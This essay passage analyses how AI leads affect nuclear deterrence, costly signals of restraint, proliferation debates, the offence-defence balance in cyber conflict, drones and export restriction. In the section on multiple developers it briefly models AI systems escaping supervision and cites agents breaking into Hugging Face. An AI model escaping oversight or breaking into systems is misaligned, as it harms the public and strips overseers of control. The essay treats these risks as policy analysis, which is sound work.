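A state that can still suffer a nuclear attack on its cities does not have a decisive strategic advantage. To gain one, it would have to reduce the harm from retaliation to a level it could accept.

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent. Better sensors might find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones might sabotage them, and automated factories might build thousands of interceptors for every missile. His main historical example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi ones. He expects AI to compress decades of military progress into a few years, so that a lead of one to three years would have the same effect.

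But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and a defence that works well against conventional weapons can fail against nuclear ones. Aschenbrenner also cites Israel and its partners, who intercepted about 99% of some 300 Iranian drones and missiles in April 2024. If all of those had carried nuclear warheads, the 1% that got through would have caused about three nuclear explosions.

China has roughly 600 nuclear warheads. The table shows what an attacker would face if each warhead had the same small chance of surviving the first strike and getting past missile defences.

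| Chance that each warhead gets through | Expected number that arrive | Chance that at least one arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6 | 99.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.6 | 45% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.06 | 6% |

The attacker would therefore have to stop about 99.99% of the warheads to have a good chance of escaping unharmed. This calculation unrealistically treats each warhead separately, when the attacker could miss or disable many at once. A single missed submarine could launch a dozen missiles, while a successful attack on the command network might disable hundreds of weapons.

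In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider it far from clear that AI could ever provide such an advantage. They cite several recent studies that share this doubt, including one by Coates, who concludes that the technical conditions make it unlikely. James Fearon reached a similar view in the Kreps collection. A rival only months behind could also use its own AI to hide its submarines, build more warheads or prepare to launch them faster. Preparing to launch faster would protect its deterrent but make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

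A decisive advantage over China or Russia therefore looks unlikely in the next few years. It is harder to rule out over a longer period, because Aschenbrenner's argument depends on robot factories and automated science that do not yet exist at the scale he describes.

Without the prospect of such an advantage, the most ambitious argument for an American lead fails, because the United States could not force a nuclear-armed China to accept its safety rules. A lead would still bring wealth, influence over smaller states and some time for caution. But caution would also be less risky, because a country that came second could still defend itself. Aschenbrenner's claim that a close race leaves no room for safety depends heavily on his belief that the winner takes everything.

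The case for balance would also change. China would have much less reason to fear for its survival or to start a preventive war. It could still fear losing a conventional war over Taiwan or suffering an attack that shut down its power grid, because nuclear threats are less believable when survival is not at stake. Concentrated power at home would still be dangerous, and a government might still act on a false belief that its deterrent was about to fail.

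### Restraint as an alternative to sharing

If fear of domination is the problem, the leading state might reduce that fear without giving away any technology. Patell and Guest propose a strategy they call restraint, in which the United States shows that it would not threaten other states' survival even if AI allowed it to. They say governments should compare restraint with the other options, but do not claim it is the best one.

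The promise is hard to make believable. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds of costly signals, which are actions whose cost lets others infer something about a state's intentions or changes its incentives.

| Kind of signal | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A public promise that would damage the state's reputation if it broke it | A dominant state may no longer care about its reputation |
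| Sunk cost | An expense now that the state can never recover | An aggressive state would pay it too |
| Installment cost | Later payments that continue whatever the state does | An aggressive state would pay them too |
| Reducible cost | Assets that a third party returns only if the state keeps its promise | The assets would have to be worth more than dominance |

A rival cannot use sunk costs to tell a restrained leader from an aggressive one, because the aggressive leader would be willing to spend more. Suppose that the leader would lose 100 in a preventive war, and that dominating its rival would be worth 500 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained leader would spend up to 100 on a signal that averts the war, while an aggressive leader would spend up to 600 because it would also gain the chance to dominate later. A penalty that falls only on a leader that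 breaks its promise works better, but it must be at least 500 to offset the gain from domination.

Such a penalty has to remain effective after the leader has become much more powerful, a difficulty Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem. A sum that seems enormous today might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had made many times larger, and foreign governments might no longer be able to punish that country.

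The type-shift problem is that intentions can change. Elections bring new leaders, and the same leaders may become more ambitious as they get closer to dominance. The United States, for example, joined a nuclear agreement with Iran in 2015 and left it in 2018 under a new president. Patell and Guest cite the agreement as a precedent for automatic penalties, because it allowed UN sanctions on Iran to return unless the Security Council voted to stop them. The sanctions did return in September 2025, despite objections from Russia and China. But they punished the weaker party, and the United States had faced no comparable penalty under the agreement for leaving.

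Foreclosure guarantees would avoid the need for trust by making domination impossible or very difficult. The United States might build AI systems that cannot design certain weapons, or that refuse to do so even when the government asks. Developers do not yet know how to make a model refuse reliably. A rival would also have to verify that the known systems had these limits and that there were no secret systems. Even a system with these limits might help with ordinary research that led to new weapons, or help build a successor without the limits.

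Patell and Guest also describe more speculative constraints. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely, so the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. It could also build missiles that disabled themselves over certain territory, which is simpler than building weapons that must judge who started a war. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept such constraints today.

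More modest steps are available now. The US government could ask developers to write respect for other states' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. Congress could require earlier notice of covert operations, and officials could promise to use new AI-derived weapons only in response to aggression. One risk is that other states might take new rules for such weapons as a sign that the United States was about to have them.

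Weak signals of restraint may be enough to prevent an attack if the rival is unsure about the danger. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 30% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 50% chance that it would then threaten China's survival. The combined risk is 9%. If signals of American restraint halve the last probability, the combined risk falls to 4.5%, which may be too low to justify an attack that could start a nuclear war. If Chinese leaders were instead certain that a decisive advantage was possible and that the United States would get it first, the risk would start at 50%, and the same signals would reduce it only to 25%.

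Restraint lets the leader keep its technology and avoids the risk that a rival would misuse it. Sharing gives the rival some protection that does not depend on the leader's good intentions. Restraint becomes more attractive as a decisive advantage becomes less likely, because the leader is then promising not to do something it probably could not do anyway.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 to August 1949, a longer lead than any AI developer has today. It used two against Japan but none against the Soviet Union, and the monopoly brought it much less influence than some officials had hoped. The Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe, supported a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia in 1948 and blockaded West Berlin that June. President Truman sent bombers to Britain, but they were not equipped to carry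 atomic bombs. An airlift kept West Berlin supplied until the Soviets lifted the blockade.

The American nuclear monopoly may have achieved more as a deterrent. It allowed the United States to cut its armed forces from about 12 million people to 1.5 million within two years while reassuring Western Europe. But nobody can show that Stalin would otherwise have invaded, since the Soviet Union was exhausted and he may never have intended to.

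Some people wanted to use the American atomic monopoly while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of atomic energy. Several American officers favoured a preventive attack, but Truman rejected the idea. The most open calls for such an attack came after the first Soviet atomic test, as Marc Trachtenberg describes in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1989).

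Military weakness was one reason. The United States had only 13 atomic bombs in 1947 and about 50 in 1948, and few aircraft that could deliver them. In May 1949 a committee of American officers, led by General Hubert Harmon, estimated that the planned atomic attack would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. Monteiro does not treat these years as unipolar, because Soviet strength on land balanced American power.

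American leaders also thought they had more time than they did. In 1948 the CIA considered 1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb. The public was tired of war, and Scott Silverstone's *Preventive War and American Democracy* (2007) emphasises a widespread belief that starting a preventive war was wrong. These reasons all favoured restraint, so it is hard to judge how much each one mattered. American restraint in the 1940s is therefore weak evidence of how a government would behave if it could disarm its rival at little risk.

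The American atomic monopoly did not reassure Stalin, who made building a Soviet bomb an urgent priority after Hiroshima. China today has a nuclear deterrent, which makes an American lead in AI less threatening to it than the atomic monopoly was to Moscow. But scarce plutonium kept the American arsenal small for years, while a developer with enough chips can run millions of copies of a new model almost at once.

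The American nuclear monopoly also provides a test of Aschenbrenner's claim that American leadership produced the nuclear non-proliferation regime. The United States failed to get international control of nuclear weapons in 1946, when it was the only country that had them. It succeeded with the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 by working with the Soviet Union, which was approaching nuclear parity and had its own reasons to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

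## Does security rise or fall as more states gain advanced AI?

The United States and the Soviet Union promoted the Non-Proliferation Treaty because they expected each additional nuclear state to make the world more dangerous. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought the spread of nuclear weapons was more likely to make the world safer, because the weapons make governments cautious. If he was right, and if AI has the same effect, a leading state may have less to fear from the spread of AI than its officials assume.

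### Waltz and Sagan on the bomb

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz (1981) argued that states are more careful when they could lose everything in a war. An attacker that wins too much risks nuclear retaliation, so it can safely fight only for small gains, which are hardly worth the risk. A state with a nuclear deterrent doesn't need to seize territory as a buffer against invasion. Its threat to retaliate is also believable, because a country usually cares more about keeping its land than its attacker does about taking it.

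Waltz answered the common worry about who would get the bomb next by arguing that even violent rulers, such as Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, became cautious when foreign punishment threatened their hold on power. He also argued that shaky governments rarely start nuclear weapons programmes, because these take years to produce results. In his view, soldiers who control the weapons may be more careful than civilians, since nobody knows what would happen after the first city is hit. A stronger state might bomb a new programme early, but the victim could rebuild unless the attacker was ready to strike again or occupy the country, and an attack would be too dangerous once the victim might have a bomb.

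Scott Sagan of Stanford University answered Waltz in their joint book, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. He argued that the military organisations and civilian bureaucracies that handle the weapons follow routines, protect their own interests and hide mistakes. He did not claim that new nuclear states would have irrational leaders. Officers tend to think war is coming anyway, so they are more willing than civilians to start one while their side is ahead. Armed forces left to themselves may also fail to build weapons that can survive a surprise attack, or to keep them safe from accidents.

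Sagan's earlier book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) describes many such accidents. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, the alarm for launching nuclear-armed fighters went off by mistake, and an officer stopped the aircraft before they took off.

Waltz could reply that this incident and all the others ended harmlessly. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate an unfair fight, because Waltz has to be right every time and Sagan only once. Governments therefore have good reason to be cautious about proliferation even if Waltz's theory predicts most cases correctly. In the worst case, according to The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, Waltz expected a few well-aimed warheads to shock both sides into stopping, but nobody has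 tested this.

The Kargil War of 1999 is the hardest case for both sides of the debate over whether the spread of nuclear weapons makes states safer. Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held Kashmir a year after both countries had tested nuclear weapons. More than 1,000 people died, so the bomb had not prevented a war. But India, which was much stronger, did not send its army across the line that divides Kashmir. The scholar Sumit Ganguly attributes this to fear of Pakistan's bomb. Another scholar, Paul Kapur, cites India's army chief, who said the government wanted the world's sympathy. The known evidence fits both accounts.

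### What the statistics can show

A simple count of wars would be a misleading measure of how nuclear weapons affect conflict, because states build the bomb when they already have dangerous enemies. Nuclear states would therefore fight more than others even if their weapons had no effect. To address this, Gartzke and Jo (2009), in *Bargaining, Nuclear Proliferation, and Interstate Disputes*, used instruments, which are factors that affect whether a state builds the bomb but should not otherwise affect whether it fights. They found that nuclear weapons raised a state's diplomatic status but did not much change how often it fought. A later team reran their code and got the same coefficient for diplomatic recognition, 0.168 with a standard error of 0.033, which confirms the arithmetic but does not show that the instruments were valid.

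Robert Rauchhaus reached a much stronger conclusion in the same year. He compared all pairs of states, year by year, and his results implied that two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than two non-nuclear states. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller reanalysed his data in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015) and found no significant difference. In a summary of the work, Bell and Miller (2013) attribute the figure to a computational error. Such implausible numbers can appear when a group in the data contains no wars, because the statistical model keeps fitting better as the estimated risk falls towards zero.

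Bell and Miller point out that most nuclear states are far apart and that war between great powers is ruinous even without the bomb, so nuclear weapons are not needed to explain the peace among them. They also tested the stability-instability paradox, the idea that two states which dare not fight a nuclear war feel freer to fight small ones. They found little evidence for the paradox once they allowed for how much each pair had fought before getting the bomb. They did find more low-level conflict between nuclear and non-nuclear states, mostly with new opponents, which suggests that the bomb may widen its owner's ambitions. That result may not hold, because *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (2023) reanalysed it with methods that allow for differences between pairs of states and found the effect fragile. The more robust finding was that other states were less likely to target a nuclear state.

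*No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) explains why such results keep changing. Between 1954 and 2010 there were only 44 pairs of states in which both had nuclear weapons, compared with 13,813 in which neither did. Most of the non-nuclear pairs had no reason to fight, yet a test that pools all the pairs gives Botswana and Costa Rica the same weight as India and Pakistan. Of the nuclear pairs, 25 had no recorded conflict, and five accounted for most of the conflict among the others.

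Bailo and Goldsmith therefore studied three rivalries separately: India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States. For each, they used a weighted mixture of other pairs of states to estimate how much the two rivals would have fought without nuclear weapons. Only one of the three rivalries fitted the prediction that nuclear weapons increase conventional fighting.

The 44 pairs of nuclear-armed states have accumulated 1,115 pair-years, and Kargil is the only clear war between any of them. If the true risk were one war in 5,000 pair-years, there would be a 20% chance of seeing at least one war by now. If it were one in 300, there would still be an 11% chance of seeing no more than one. The record therefore cannot reliably distinguish between two risks that differ by a factor of almost 17.

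The historical record is even weaker evidence about the risk of nuclear war. The world has had at least two nuclear states since 1949, and none has used the bomb in that time. If the yearly chance of use had been 1%, the odds of getting through 77 years without it would have been 46%. At 3% a year they would have been about 10%, which is too high to rule out that level of risk.

The period before a state has the bomb may be the most dangerous. *Conventional Wisdom?* (Sobek, Foster and Robison, 2012), a study of conflicts from 1945 to 2001, describes the path to nuclear weapons as often violent, even though having them brings benefits. Opponents have a reason to settle disputes by force before the weapons arrive, another example of the commitment problem.

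### Where AI breaks the comparison

Waltz's optimism about the spread of nuclear weapons rested on features that AI mostly lacks. He thought it fortunate that the weapons spread slowly, with seven states acquiring them in 35 years. An open-weight model can reach every country on the day its developer publishes it, so governments get no time to adjust to one new owner before the next appears.

AI also has many uses short of war. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann argue in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* that nuclear weapons are poor tools for blackmail. A threat works best if the state making it could seize what it wants anyway, or could carry out the threat with little harm to itself. Nuclear weapons allow neither, but a capable AI model might allow both. A government could use one to steal a weapons design instead of demanding it, or to shut down a port for a day, and the victim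 would be very unlikely to respond with nuclear weapons.

Rival states already look for ways to hurt each other short of open war. In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) added a measure of indirect conflict to the usual data and found such conflict significantly more likely between two nuclear states. AI would give such states another way to fight indirectly.

A state can copy another state's software weapons far more easily than it can seize a warhead. The US National Security Agency reportedly wrote a program called EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. An anonymous group published it in April 2017, and within a month hackers whom the American and British governments linked to North Korea had built it into a worm called WannaCry. WannaCry infected computers in about 150 countries and led British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments.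 A stolen or published AI model would allow a series of such attacks, because it could find new flaws after defenders had repaired the old ones.

It is also harder to see whether a state has advanced AI than whether it has nuclear weapons. Waltz thought peace was safer when each side could judge the other's strength, and nuclear tests and missile parades make that easier. A government that trains or copies a model in secret reveals much less. If it proves its strength by breaking into a rival's network, it also reveals how it got in. Rivals may therefore underestimate each other and take risks they would otherwise avoid, or overestimate each other and arm against a threat that does not exist.

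Waltz also noted that missiles do not have to fight other missiles, so an old one stays useful after a rival builds a better one. He contrasted this with the British battleship Dreadnought, whose guns made older battleships obsolete in 1906. AI models are more like battleships, because when one model attacks a network that another defends, the newer one may win easily. A state with last year's model therefore lacks the lasting deterrent that old missiles provide.

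Waltz's argument is weakest when AI passes to groups that are not states. He expects rulers to show restraint because they want a country left to rule. A criminal gang or terrorist cell has no cities to lose, and its victims may never learn who attacked them. As far as anyone knows, such groups have never had nuclear weapons, because producing plutonium or highly enriched uranium takes a large industry, but they could run an open-weight model on some rented chips.

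### Does AI favour attack or defence?

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending with the technology of the time. If AI favours defence, its spread could make most states safer, because they could protect themselves without frightening their neighbours. If it favours attack, each new owner adds a danger, because even peaceful states may feel pressure to strike first.

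*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) showed that a technology need not favour one side permanently. When attackers and defenders both invest more, the extra effort in some contests helps attackers at first and defenders later. On a thinly guarded border, for example, an invader may have too few troops to exploit a gap if both armies are tiny. As both armies grow, the invader gains more, until the defender has enough soldiers to cover the whole border. After that, further growth on both sides favours the defence.

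Software flaws can follow the same pattern. Suppose a program has ten flaws and each side has the same chance of finding any one of them. The defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker gets in if it finds at least one that the defender has missed.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
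| 99% | 9% |

Better AI raises the share of flaws that each side finds, shown in the left column. The program becomes much less safe until each side finds half of the flaws, and then becomes safer again. It is unclear where the world now stands in this table. The four-month lag that AISI measured on short hacking tasks in July 2026 suggests that attackers and defenders are both improving quickly, with defenders slightly ahead if they get the closed models first. Anthropic restricted its release of Mythos 5 in June to give defenders that advantage, but Washington's order took the model away for at least two weeks.

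Four months' warning helps only those who install repairs in that time. The victims of WannaCry had not installed a repair that Microsoft released two months before the attack. In the example, an attacker that finds 90% of flaws is almost certain to get into a machine whose owner never installs repairs. Better AI may therefore protect the customers of large cloud companies, which update their systems automatically, while exposing hospitals, factories and poorer governments with old equipment. The table also assumes a fixed number of flaws. If companies use AI to write far more code, they will add new flaws while they repair the old ones.

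### What drones have done

Armed drones offer evidence from a military technology that has already spread widely. Before 2011, only the United States, Britain and Israel had them. By 2019, according to Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann, 18 more countries did, and most of these had bought from China. The United States had refused to sell to many of the same buyers, which slowed the spread but could not stop it once another supplier entered the market.

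In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg ran four wargames in which national security professionals handled an invented crisis. Each group faced the same scenario, except that the enemy shot down a drone in some versions and a crewed aircraft in others. Players who had lost only a drone retaliated with more restraint. A real case from June 2019 is consistent with this finding. After Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, Donald Trump told reporters that losing a pilot would have made a big difference, and that evening he called off a planned strike.

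Drones also make governments more willing to act, because no pilot's life is at risk. If drones tripled the number of incidents and halved the chance that each would escalate, the expected number of escalations would still rise by half. Wargames can show how people respond to one incident, but not how many incidents a new technology will cause.

Drones have had mixed effects on the balance of power in recent wars. Azerbaijan, the richer side, attacked Armenia in 2020 and defeated it with Turkish and Israeli drones. Ukraine, a weaker defender with almost no navy, used cheap sea drones to drive much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet away from Ukraine's coast. In Yemen, the Houthis, an armed movement without a recognised state, have used drones and missiles to disrupt one of the world's main shipping routes, which once only navies could do. The spread of AI could easily help richer attackers, weaker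 defenders and armed groups all at once.

### Ten developers instead of two

Sagan's worry about accidents applies to AI even if no state intends any harm. Suppose each frontier developer has a 2% chance every year of a serious loss of control, in which its systems escape supervision and do great damage. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such event among *n* developers in a given year is 1 − 0.98^*n*. That is about 4% for two developers and 18% for ten, which rises to about 33% and 87% over a decade.

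In practice, the risks would be correlated, because developers use similar chips, data and methods. If every developer relied on the same method, and it failed either for all of them or for none, adding developers would not change the chance of a failure. It would make a failure worse, though, because all of them would lose control of their systems at once and none would have a working system to help contain the damage.

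| Source of the risk | One developer | Two | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% for each, all independent | 2% | 4% | 18% |
| 1% shared by all, 1% independent for each | 2% | 3% | 10% |
| 2%, entirely shared | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Shared safety method: 1% shared, 0.5% independent | 1.5% | 2% | 6% |

In the last row, all developers share a safety method that prevents three-quarters of each developer's separate accidents but has a 1% chance of failing for everybody. The method makes a group of ten developers much safer and a group of two about twice as safe. It still makes sense for some developers to keep a different method in reserve, in case the shared one fails.

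Safety methods would have to be very good to offset the risk added by having more developers. For ten independent developers to be as safe together as two that each carry a 2% risk, each of the ten would have to reduce its own risk to about 0.4%. Newcomers may start with less experience than the leaders and more pressure to catch up.

The risk of accidents depends partly on what is transferred. A state that receives a finished model and runs it unchanged also receives its flaws, so it shares most of its risk with the original owner. If a state instead receives training methods and chips, it will build a new model, which can fail in new ways. For accidents alone, handing over one well-tested model looks safer than helping ten countries train their own. But a recipient can remove a model's safeguards or give it more dangerous tasks, and the owner's tests are then little evidence that it is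 safe.

The 2% is only an assumption. Developers have had small losses of control, such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by agents built on OpenAI's models, but nobody has a sound way to estimate the yearly probability of a disaster from them.

### Restrict the spread or prepare for it?

The case for restriction is simplest for weapons that a few people could use to kill millions. If a model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, the number of owners matters more than their average character, because a single malicious owner could cause a catastrophe. Defenders have to prepare for every kind of attack, since an attacker can choose one they haven't prepared for. Even temporary restriction is useful because it delays the danger.

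Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in April 2025 that non-proliferation is the wrong approach to most misuse of AI. The cost of reaching any given capability keeps falling, so a government that wants to stop others from reaching it must control ever smaller amounts of compute and watch ever more people. She prefers to use "adaptation buffers", the periods between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. During that time, governments and companies can repair software, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile medical supplies.

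The November 2026 limit on rented chips illustrates her point. Today, 750 H100s would need more than fifty years to train a model as large as Grok 4. If training becomes three times as efficient every year, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about two years if they started three years from now, and in eight months if they started a year later. The government would then have to lower the threshold until it caught ordinary businesses, or accept that the capability had spread.

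The best reply is that the buffers may be far too short. Open-weight models reach the leaders' cyber skills after four to seven months. If the lag in biology is similar, it is shorter than the eleven months that the fastest vaccine programme in history took in 2020 to get from the published genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus to the first approval of a fully tested vaccine. Power companies often take years to replace vulnerable equipment. Governments therefore need restrictions to give them time to adapt to such dangers. By Toner's own reasoning, they could use a temporary control to finish a particular preparation before the capability spreads.

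Permanent restriction also has a political weakness. Proposals to limit dangerous AI often depend on a club of advanced states that controls chips and other inputs. Hatz notes that such clubs risk deepening the divide between states, a complaint governments have long made about the nuclear regime. She also reports Boudreaux's view that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop other states from acquiring nuclear weapons. The United States and China have no comparable understanding about AI, and China benefits from releasing open models. An American attempt to restrict open models would fail without China's help.

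Smaller states have a strong claim to AI for their own defence. Attackers will have capable models regardless, and a small country needs similar models to find flaws in its networks, spot intruders and respond at machine speed. A supplier can argue that hosted access is enough for this and that handing over the weights would arm attackers as well, which is a good argument for a country that trusts its supplier. But the order of June 2026 cut off British and Canadian users overnight, and a government can hardly base its national defence on a service that may disappear during a crisis. An older model on its own machines would at least give it a fallback.

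Other advocates of wider access are more worried about the leading powers than about criminals. If only the United States and China have advanced AI, every other country depends on their restraint, and a balance between the two does not oblige either to respect other countries. Several independent AI powers would make domination harder, just as Waltz thought the British and French bombs complicated Soviet plans. But a copied model gives a middle power much less independence than a bomb did. France could deter the Soviet Union with a far smaller arsenal because the threat of a few warheads hitting Moscow was enough. A country with a hundredth of America's chips cannot hurt the United States in a comparable way, and its model will soon be out of date.

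Middle powers could pool their chips, which would help them more than pooling warheads did. Waltz thought governments would not trust an ally with a decision that might destroy them, but several governments can share a data centre without taking that risk. However, wider access may protect states better than it protects people. The models that help a small country resist a superpower can also help its rulers read every citizen's messages, and neither a non-proliferation regime nor an adaptation buffer is designed to prevent such domestic surveillance.
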